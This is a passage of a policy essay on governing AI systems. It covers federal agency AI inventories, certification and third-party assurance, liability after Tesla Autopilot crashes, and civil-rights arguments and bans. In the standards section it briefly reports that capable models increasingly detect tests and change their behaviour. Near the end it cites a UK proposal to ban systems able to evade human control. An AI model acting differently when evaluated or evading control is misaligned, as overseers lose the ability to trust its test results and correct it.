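The Environmental Protection Agency instead reclassified a records-management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails is seldom a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The Department of Energy was also one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had waived independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

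The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory and did not answer the reporters. A missing update does not prove that a department ignored the rules, and Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days. But outsiders could not tell whether Homeland Security, whose AI uses include the Mobile Fortify face-matching app, had complied. The Biden administration had already required similar practices from December 2024, as Just Security describes, and FedScoop reported that OMB granted Homeland Security five short extensions under those earlier rules.

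The memo had some effect, since agencies withdrew several systems that they might otherwise have kept. It worked least well as a source of public evidence, because a completed inventory field doesn't prove that the entry is accurate. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has recommended that Homeland Security check the accuracy of its inventory entries, and lists that recommendation as open.

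### Who decides what is high-impact

Homeland Security posted its update months after the deadline. Sources told FedScoop that a late update was better than none, but FedScoop itself judged that some of the changes raised more questions than they answered. Since then, the main dispute has been over which systems the rules cover.

On 27 August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting its work. OPM wanted to encourage agencies it considered too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM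 memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries argues that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets the job, and that agencies could now use it without the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

OPM's reasoning holds only if an official examines every application. If the official reads just the fifty that the software ranked highest out of a thousand, nobody has independently reviewed the other 950. OMB's memo also says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and it lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

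Other agencies have made similar judgments. Health and Human Services rated only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, and downgraded several that it had once rated higher. Two is far fewer than the 90 at Veterans Affairs, even allowing for the much larger scale on which Veterans Affairs treats patients. Homeland Security decided that ELITE, a lead-generating tool from the data company Palantir, was not high-impact because it only produces addresses in a standard format, FedScoop reported, although an address may be all an agent needs to find someone.

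An outsider, the inspector general, checked the Small Business Administration's reporting. The agency had reported no high-impact uses in April. In September the inspector general described a pilot, missing from the agency's inventory, that used AI to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said it was not high-impact, even though it might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), and OMB's list does include detecting fraud against government services. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

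These cases show the main weakness of self-management. An agency takes on seven new duties if it rates a system high-impact and almost none if it rates it lower, so even honest officials have a reason to prefer the lower rating. Companies that use AI face a similar temptation. The simplest fix would be to leave daily risk management with the organisation and give someone else the final decision on which systems need it.

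### Independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue more broadly, in a paper for the Digital Trust Council, that developers should test their own models but cannot earn trust through self-attestation, or vouching for themselves. A careful company and a careless one can publish the same promises, and customers have no way to tell the companies apart. The careful company has paid for testing but cannot charge more for its product, so it has little financial reason to continue. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the used-car trade, where buyers who cannot spot a bad car offer less for all of them.

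A company that publishes its system's weaknesses may even lose money, because regulators, competitors and people who might sue it can use that information against it. Companies can avoid this by keeping quiet. Investors are poorly equipped to identify and reward the better firm. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73 percent thought companies with stronger practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good.

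One proposal is certification by an independent body with no conflict of interest. The body would examine the whole deployed system and give it a grade that buyers can compare. The lowest grade would rely on evidence that responsible companies already have, such as test results and incident records. Higher grades would require evidence of benefit, for example that patients got treatment sooner.

A voluntary certificate would help a hospital choose between two AI systems that read medical scans. It would do less for a rejected job applicant or a person whom an agent scans on the street, because neither of them is the buyer. To protect them, someone would have to make the certificate a condition of use, and the scheme would then no longer be voluntary.

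### A prototype for outside assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for an outside assessor and ran a first trial of it. The assessor identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the communities it affects. A chart shows what each role should have done at each stage, from deciding to use AI to monitoring the finished product. The assessor interviews these people and collects data, code and documents. For each topic, the assessor grades both the process and its result on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives an overall grade and recommends improvements. One possible grade is that the organisation did not allow enough access for an evaluation.

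The team tried the procedure on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The assessors interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second.

They found problems that a test of the model alone would have missed. The company had built its tagging tool largely because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member wanted to know how the model affected people and had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that model, and some knowledge of it was lost when people left. Kim and colleagues conclude that outside assessment is most valuable early, before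 an organisation has spent much money on a bad idea.

The trial was small, and the people who designed the procedure also carried it out. They collected no data on how either system performed, so they tested only the half of the method that deals with process, not the half that deals with results. They interviewed nobody from the communities affected. Most of the six outside experts they consulted thought the procedure sound overall, though one found it too general and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. The trial shows that an outsider can uncover real problems by asking the right people, but not that systems improve as a result.

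### Who pays the auditor

One of the six experts, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues agree that the incentives do not yet exist. Each interview took one to two hours, and a full assessment would also require specialists to examine data and code.

If the company pays for the audit, it can choose an auditor who is unlikely to embarrass it. This is a long-standing problem in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and approved accounts that hid its debts. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped sponsor the research by Kim and colleagues, as did NIST. That is no reason to dismiss their results, but accounting firms would gain from a rule that made such assessments compulsory. Papakonstantinou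 and colleagues acknowledge that industry could capture the certifiers too. They call for public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and regular checks that different certifiers reach similar verdicts.

An inspector general is a better model, because the agency's managers neither choose nor pay the office that examines them. In the private sector, buyers could share the cost. If ten hospitals each supplied 40 scans with bleeds and the tool again caught 95 percent, the plausible range for its detection rate would shrink from 83–99 percent to about 92–97 percent. Each hospital would still need to check its own results, because a good average could hide poor performance at one of them.

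### Standards without agreed tests

Even a well-paid and honest auditor needs a test that another auditor could repeat. The European Union has had difficulty defining such tests in the standards for its AI Act, its main law on AI, which puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk.

The Act combines compulsory duties with voluntary standards. It mostly states what a system must achieve and leaves the methods to the standards, which the European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Their joint committee produces drafts, consultants check each clause against the law, and national bodies vote. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Companies may use another method, but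 must then prove it is adequate.

Bisconti and Galisai explain why the drafting is hard. Some models give different answers to the same input. Engineers can suppress this in a laboratory by fixing the software, the hardware and the random numbers, but the system may then behave differently from the one in service. Small changes in the test data can cause a large drop in performance. Frequent updates make old results unreliable, and repeating every test after each update could cost too much. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, the most capable models also increasingly detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

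Bisconti and Galisai think standards remain possible if their writers stop expecting identical outputs. Two laboratories would have to obtain measurements within a stated margin of each other after varying the conditions in an agreed way. A general standard would define the families of tests, and separate documents for medicine, transport and other fields would set the thresholds for passing. Where the right threshold is unknown, a company would release the system in stages and watch for harm. This seems the most practical plan, but it gives up part of the original case for voluntary standards, since each hospital would no longer choose its own threshold.

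In the United States, NIST is working on common tests for AI models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen, so the grades should be harder to inflate. Because the grades will cover only the model, a hospital will still need to test a tool on its own scans to find out how it performs with the hospital's scanners, patients and night-shift staff.

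## The case for relying on existing law and liability

If a patient's bleed goes unnoticed because a hospital never tested its scan-reading tool, the patient can already sue, whether or not the hospital followed NIST's framework. People who would rely on existing law think the threat of such lawsuits, together with current regulators, makes new approval requirements for AI unnecessary. They add that requirements written now would measure the wrong things, and that delaying AI systems until they are approved would lead to deaths.

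The Trump administration holds a version of this view, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, has developed the position in more detail. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* recommends AI-specific regulation for only four of 28 common concerns. For the rest, it recommends general laws, research, voluntary standards or nothing new. Data breaches, for example, were common long before chatbots, so ITIF wants one federal law on reporting them, whatever software was involved.

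ITIF's four exceptions are harmful decisions, safety risks, fraud and government surveillance, which cover much of what robotaxis, scan readers and face-matching apps do. It wants federal officials to review new police technology against constitutional standards before deployment, and the Justice Department to test it independently. ITIF and supporters of proof before deployment therefore disagree less than it seems from the slogans. They disagree most over hiring, because ITIF thinks discrimination by AI needs no new regulation.

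### Laws that already apply

Existing law varies widely between the four sectors. A company generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before selling an AI tool that reads medical scans. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a defect. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. The Constitution limits police searches, but few statutes deal specifically with face matching.

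Regulators can achieve a lot with these powers. In December 2023, after a two-year NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, makes on whether the driver is paying attention. But the cars had been on the road for years by then, and four months later NHTSA opened a second investigation because cars with the fix were still crashing.

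Some early rules fixed the wrong measure. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", when the software gave up control or the test driver took over. A company could improve its figures by testing on empty suburban roads or telling its drivers to intervene less, and neither would make the car safer. Federal standards also assumed a human driver. General Motors asked in 2022 for permission to deploy a robotaxi without a steering wheel, and shelved the vehicle in 2024 without receiving an answer. These examples are a stronger argument for writing rules carefully than for having none. A regulator can require a safety case without prescribing one statistic for every car.

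### The cost of delay

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so it could be very costly to postpone a technology that prevents crashes. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, estimated that cost for the research organisation RAND. They compared a policy of releasing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people with a policy of waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives these figures for one pair of scenarios:

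| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | About 90% safer |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting costs 520,000 lives in this comparison. A simplified formula shows where they come from:

lives saved in a year = deaths with human drivers × share of miles the new cars drive × how much safer they are

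Suppose human drivers would cause 37,000 deaths a year. In their first year, self-driving cars might drive 1 percent of all miles and be 10 percent safer, which saves 37 lives. Once they drive 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer, they save about 26,600 lives a year. Nearly all the benefit comes in the later years, and early release helps mainly by making that benefit arrive sooner.

The same arithmetic could favour releasing a car that is 10 percent more dangerous than a human driver. The car would cause 37 extra deaths in the first year, a small number compared with the lives it would save later if it learns quickly. Kalra and Groves do not propose releasing such a car, but the example shows that Koopman's objection to judging cars by an average also applies to judging them by total lives saved.

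Kalra and Groves's result depends on the assumption that autonomous cars need wide use to improve quickly, and they thought rapid improvement without it implausible. They varied other conditions across 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long run in every one. Because all 500 came from the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

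Experience since 2017 counts against the main assumption. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. The cars that Waymo recalled in 2026 were only about one in every 75,000 vehicles on American roads, yet by the company's own figures its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. A company can evidently improve a driverless car a great deal with a small fleet, which favours release in stages over either policy RAND compared. Kalra also thought that the right answer was "probably somewhere in between".

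The delay argument still has force against a slow regulator. The figure of 520,000 lives over 20 years of waiting averages 26,000 a year. If a regulator holds back a safer car and this delays the whole rollout by a year, the delay could kill more people than any plausible series of robotaxi crashes.

### How lawsuits can make products safer

Liability can make a company careful without an official telling it what to do. Suppose a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road costs $100 a car, and a company sells 500,000 cars. Fitting them all would cost $50 million. Without the cameras, ten more people would die and courts would award each family $10 million, or $100 million in total. A company that expects to pay that much will fit the cameras.

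But if only one family in four wins, the expected bill falls to $25 million, and leaving the cameras out is cheaper. Punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, can restore the incentive to install them. In this example, total damages in each successful case would have to be four times the harm.

The best-known test of this theory for driving software is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

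Florida courts ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs named three missing features: a restriction on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The first amounts to enforcing the system's operational domain. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the blame on McGee, who had already settled, and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

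Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

The Chamber and its allies argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that McGee overrode the software by pressing the accelerator, and that extra braking features can make a car stop for hazards that do not exist. They say that if a company must pay because it offered one safety feature without three others, it may offer none. This worry is reasonable, although Cadillac had been selling a system with the first two features since 2017. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot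 crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million.

These briefs expose a difficulty for the wider position, because liability can replace approval only if careless companies actually have to pay. Someone who opposes both approval requirements and large verdicts needs to explain what else will make companies careful.

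### Harm that never reaches a verdict

The Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict, and Tesla kept selling cars with Autopilot during that time. The family also had an unusually strong case. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would recover nothing. Tesla had won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot in 2023, according to *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* (Nayak, 2023).

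Proving what caused a crash requires data that the manufacturer often controls. Tesla told the Benavides plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

Settlements also keep evidence out of public view. Tesla had refused to settle the Benavides case for $60 million, according to Carrier Management (2025), but within weeks of the verdict it settled two other fatal cases on confidential terms. It later settled a case in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles an hour. The judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. The settlements suggest that the verdict made such cases more expensive for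 Tesla, but engineers and other drivers cannot learn from them what went wrong.

In hiring, most harm never leads to a settlement. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored the application, and one rejection does not show how the software treats other applicants. The lawsuit over Workday's screening software is a rare exception. The sums are also smaller. For sex, religious and disability discrimination, federal law caps combined compensatory and punitive damages, not counting lost pay, at $300,000 per person, even against the largest employers.

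Government enforcement could fill some of this gap, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Biased software is most likely to lead to cases of this kind. Applicants can still sue on their own if they discover the bias.

### Whether assurance slows adoption

Opponents argue that approval requirements slow the adoption of useful products. Many supporters reply that assurance speeds adoption, because people avoid technology they distrust. Surveys give this reply some support. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, about four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance measures were in place.

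Many people use AI even though they do not trust it. In the same study, 66 percent used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In the countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had risen. In early 2025 the motoring organisation AAA found that 13 percent of American drivers would trust a self-driving car and 61 percent were afraid to ride in one. A robotaxi company can grow despite such distrust because it needs only a willing minority in a few cities. Waymo was providing about 200,000 paid rides a week at the time, and more than half a million by late 2026.

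The evidence that approval blocks adoption is not much better. Medical devices face the strictest entry requirements of the four sectors, yet companies have brought more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices to market. Nobody knows how many more they would have introduced under looser rules, or how many of those would have worked.

Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, is the usual example of the consequences of losing trust. In August 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car began its fallback manoeuvre of pulling over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

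California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not initially shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise halted its service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. After spending more than $10 billion on the robotaxis, GM stopped funding them in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

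Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt". When a backlash came, it halted Cruise, but Waymo kept driving in the same city and grew. Cruise lost its regulator's confidence before it could find out whether passengers would return. Better hazard analysis might have caught the dangerous fallback, and prompt disclosure might have shortened the suspension. This evidence suggests that assurance does more to protect a company's permission to operate than to attract customers.

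### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Benavides's family sued under Florida law, and most product-liability claims depend on state law. Many opponents of approval requirements want the federal government to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws so that companies do not face 50 sets of rules. If Congress pre-empted state law too broadly, it would also abolish the liability that is supposed to make approval unnecessary.

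As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no such law. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, citing Colorado's AI Act as an example. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, says the president cannot eliminate state laws, and EPIC denies that the FTC can pre-empt them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the challenges to it.

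The main proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. That improves the prospects of Trahan's version, but Trump could veto it.

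The bill preserves generally applicable law and state rules for those who deploy or use AI. Lawsuits like the Benavides case could therefore continue, and a state could still regulate an employer's use of a résumé screener, but it might no longer be able to require the underlying model's developer to undergo an audit. The distinction between developer and deployer is less clear for Waymo, which both develops its software and operates the cars, and a court might have to decide which duties a state could still impose on it.

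## The case for civil-rights protections and bans on some uses

Advocates of civil-rights protections want rights that each person affected by AI can use, and they want some uses of AI banned. They are concerned with people such as the job applicant rejected with the help of software, the benefit claimant whom a program accuses of fraud, and the person whom an agent scans on the street. They think the other views leave such people with too little power. Safety cases are written for regulators and certificates for buyers, and a lawsuit helps only people who can find out what happened to them. If a rejected applicant never learns that software was involved, it makes little difference to them whether the law puts a duty on the software's developer or on the employer.

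### What the Blueprint asks for

The best-known American statement of these rights is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped write it while working at the White House. The *Blueprint* applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, even if its software is simple.

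The Blueprint has five principles, which can be illustrated by a company that wants software to screen job applicants. Under the principle of safe and effective systems, the company would test the software before using it and have it independently evaluated. Protection from algorithmic discrimination would require it to look for unjustified differences between groups, both before and after deployment. Data privacy would limit it to the data it strictly needs. Under "notice and explanation", it would tell applicants in plain language that it uses the software, who is responsible for it, and why it produced a particular result. Under the last principle, applicants could opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate", and could ask a person to reconsider the decision and correct mistakes.

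The Blueprint also says that testing may lead to a decision not to deploy a system or to withdraw it. Reviewers need these options because they cannot stop a system that should not exist if they can only recommend improvements.

The Blueprint states that it is not government policy and creates no legal rights, although memorandum M-25-21 later required federal agencies to follow some similar practices. The Blueprint also accepts that notice may be inappropriate in law enforcement, so it gives the least protection to people whom police scan on the street.

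### The argument from systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, think that most debates about the ethics of AI start too late. Deborah Raji is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the co-authors worked at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who weighs a system's benefits against its harms, or asks whether it treats groups equally, usually assumes that it does its job.
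2. Many systems in use do not do their job.
3. A system that does not work has no benefits to set against its harms, so it should not be on the market.
4. Its makers should therefore have to show that it works before anyone debates how to use it ethically.

For the second premise, they analysed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, failed under real conditions, or could not do what the seller had promised.

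The British government relied on voice-recognition software to find foreign students who had sent someone else to take their English test. The testing company classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 people were wrongly accused. Idaho used a formula that cut the support disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure. The formula's designers had discarded two-thirds of their records because they contained errors and data that made no sense.

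These cases show that failures can be serious, but not how common they are. Raji and colleagues drew them from a database of incidents and controversies, which seldom includes systems that work. Some of the systems they discuss did not use machine learning, and current AI is far more capable than AI was in 2021. But better models do not help when the data a task needs cannot exist. Police records, for instance, include only crimes that people reported or officers noticed, so no model can learn from them where all crimes occur.

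The conclusion holds even if the second premise is exaggerated. A company with a working product should be able to show that it works, and an applicant should not have to prove that it doesn't. People who prefer existing law can also use the argument. Raji and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading claims about a product, and that discrimination cases are easier to win when a tool does not predict what it is supposed to.

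### The argument against predicting individuals' futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), including the Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, make a narrower argument in *Against Predictive Optimization*. It covers "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about them on that prediction. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example. A tool that finds bleeding in a scan is not, because it detects something already present. A résumé screener counts if it predicts job performance, but not if it only imitates past recruiters' decisions.

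Developers usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that a system with power over people is legitimate only if it delivers the benefits that led the public to accept it. They describe seven flaws that undermine those promises and, in their view, come from the method itself.

Five of the flaws affect accuracy, or whether accuracy leads to good decisions:

- A correct prediction may not show what to do. A college may predict that two students will drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a move to another city. Tutoring will help only the first.
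- Developers often cannot measure what they care about. They want to predict crime, but their data record arrests.
- The people in the data differ from the people whom the tool judges. In some places that use a pre-trial tool called the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it. A score that meant a 20 percent risk in the data might mean about 2 percent there.
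- Lives are hard to predict. COMPAS could draw on 137 facts about a defendant, yet a simple formula with two facts was nearly as accurate, and so were people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
- People adapt to the measure. One proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by how many years a patient would live after the transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance, which gave them a reason to neglect their kidneys.

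The sixth flaw concerns fairness, and it is partly mathematical. Suppose a tool labels defendants high-risk or low-risk, and the labels mean the same thing in two groups: 60 percent of high-risk defendants reoffend, and 10 percent of low-risk ones do. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the errors cannot be equal:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
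| Labelled high-risk | 800 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk, will not reoffend | 320 of 500 (64%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

Among defendants who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than six times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group B. The developer could equalise these error rates, but a "high-risk" label would then correspond to a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. Which kind of fairness matters more is not a technical question. The recorded reoffending rates may differ because police arrest one group more readily.

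People need an explanation and a way to correct mistakes, but providing these takes staff time that the software was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, officials using an algorithm to detect benefit fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Many of them had no way to correct the data, and the scandal brought down the government.

Wang and colleagues checked eight prominent tools for all seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every tool. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that anyone who wants to use one must first answer each objection. The burden is heavier where people have little choice or the consequences are severe, so using a tool to decide whether to jail a defendant needs far more justification than using one to advertise a holiday.

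The 56 findings are weaker than they sound. Many rest on circumstantial evidence or on studies of similar tools, and Wang and colleagues chose the eight tools for their importance, not at random. Most of the flaws are also matters of degree, since no method of choosing people predicts perfectly. Engineers could fix some of them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), by Raji, Narayanan, Venkatasubramanian and others, belongs to a growing field that combines machine learning with methods for measuring the effects of decisions. These methods could help a college find the students who would benefit from tutoring. But they need more data and sometimes years of follow-up, so a vendor could no longer sell the same cheap tool to every college.

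Two of the proposed remedies also conflict. The more fully an employer explains its scores, the easier it becomes for applicants to game them.

### Uses that accuracy cannot justify

The argument for bans is that some systems do harm because they work well. It differs from the concerns raised so far, which a good enough system could in principle resolve. A face-matching system that correctly identifies everyone at a demonstration will frighten more people away from protesting than one that is often wrong. If people have a right to protest without the police recording their names, a lower error rate does not weaken that right.

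Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Narayanan says that a search for disparities does not address whether this is wrong, though he does not say that it always is.

A ban can also rest on the first argument, that a task is impossible. Many researchers doubt that software can read emotions reliably from faces. This reason for a ban would disappear if someone showed that it can, whereas better face matching would strengthen the case against using it on protesters.

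The European Union's AI Act contains bans of both kinds. Since February 2025 it has prohibited:

- manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect;
- social scoring, which means rating people's conduct or character and treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did;
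- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation;
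- live biometric identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing imminent attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the AI Act's bans to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary from July. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

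Most of the bans are narrow. The ban on crime prediction covers only decisions based "solely" on a prediction, so police may use one alongside other evidence. The ban on inferring emotions does not cover shops. Police may search recorded footage for a face under separate rules.

### The UK committee's report

Britain has no equivalent list. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of 12 members from both Houses of Parliament, recommended one in September 2026 in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). After taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings, it concluded that existing law is "patchy and confused" and that large developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems.

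The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. The committee wants a new law and a single independent regulator. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, everyone in the supply chain would have to check for risks to human rights, and organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people.

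The proposed bans cover subliminal techniques, inferring emotions, and inappropriate uses of profiling or biometric data, with the details left to a public consultation. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a further recommendation to prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to "evade effective human control". Four years earlier, Raji and colleagues called worries about losing control of AI "extremely premature". The ban on very powerful systems would be harder to write than the others because officials would have to judge what a system might do before anyone had built it.

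The recommendations do not bind the government. They are based on testimony and legal analysis, not new tests of AI systems, so they are better evidence of gaps in the law than of how often AI causes harm.

### Biased people and the cost of a ban

Judges, recruiters and caseworkers are also biased and inconsistent, and they often cannot explain their decisions. Two judges, for example, may treat the same defendant differently. Replacing a bad algorithm with a person who makes worse decisions would not help anyone.

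Narayanan cites a simulation of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime, and reduce racial disparities at the same time. If courts could achieve even a quarter of those gains, refusing to use the algorithm would keep many people in jail unnecessarily.

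One good reply is that a simulation assumes judges will follow the algorithm. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, largely because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere. Another good reply is that the simulation doesn't show whether the risk justifies jail at all. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

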